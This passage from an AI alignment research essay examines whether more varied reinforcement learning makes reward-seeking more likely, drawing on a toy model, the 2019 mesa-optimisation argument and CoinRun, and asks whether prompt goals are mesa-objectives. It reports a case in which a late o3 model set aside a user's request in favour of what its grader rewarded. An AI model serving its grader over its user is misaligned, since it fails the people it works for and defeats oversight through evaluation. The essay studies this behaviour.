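Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, a post built around a toy model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Variety might matter because it gives tricks that work in only one environment fewer chances to be reinforced. If a million training attempts are split evenly across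 ten environments, such a trick has 100,000 chances. With 1,000 environments, it has 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere has a million chances in both cases.

In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line when the reasoning's initial frequency and the variety of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in initial frequency can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

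The diversity model from 2019 relies on similar reasoning, that a general method helps in more environments than a specialised one. Hubinger and colleagues applied this reasoning to the ability to search, and their formula had no term for the objective. The newer argument applies it to the objective, because every environment in this kind of training has a grader, whatever else varies. The two predictions are compatible, since varied training could produce a capable search and also aim it at reward.

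Variety alone does not favor reward-seeking over "do what the user intends", though, because that goal also applies in every environment and earns the same reward wherever the grader is accurate. Reward-seeking gains an advantage where a model can exploit the grader's mistakes, or where the grader's preferences are easier to work out than the user's. Improving graders might therefore matter more than reducing variety.

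More varied training tasks are also a weaker remedy here than for the agents in CoinRun. Putting the coin in random places lowered the reward of agents that simply ran to the right. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a reward-seeker that correctly predicts its grader earns high reward on every training task, so adding tasks does not discourage reward-seeking. Training would need some other way to make the strategy score badly, which is difficult because the strategy is to do whatever scores well.

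### Whether a goal in a prompt is a mesa-objective

When a model works on a Countdown problem, it judges each attempt by whether the result equals the target in the prompt. If the target changes from 32 to 33, a different attempt succeeds. The model's written search therefore has a criterion that distinguishes between options and is easy to replace. Once the model has read the prompt, its activations presumably also represent that criterion. On a literal reading of the three-part definition, the goal in the prompt would then be the objective of the search.

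But the number 32 comes from the prompt, not from training. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with objectives that arise in training and carry over to new situations, whereas this objective lasts only as long as the prompt. The exit search in the twelve-square maze reads the exit's position from its input, but its objective is to reach the exit, wherever that is. Similarly, a goal in a prompt is an input to some more lasting disposition. If that disposition works through a search, the mesa-objective might be to do what the prompt asks, or to do whatever the grader will reward.

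These possibilities lead to different behaviour when the prompt and the grader conflict. In one example that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number, but accompanying data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones. In its reasoning, the model explicitly set aside the user's request in favour of the grader. The request was a goal that the model could read and understand, but it did not control the outcome. In Shah's travel assistant example, the request would correspond to Sacramento, which remains the destination only while some other part of the system keeps choosing it.

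Changing the prompt is therefore a limited form of retargeting. It redirects the search as long as the model is disposed to adopt the prompt's goal, but it doesn't change that disposition. Replacing a mesa-objective in Wentworth's sense would mean changing whatever led the late version of o3 to prefer the grader. That might be a represented goal or a set of habits that favour graders in situations resembling training, and the belief experiments cannot distinguish the two.
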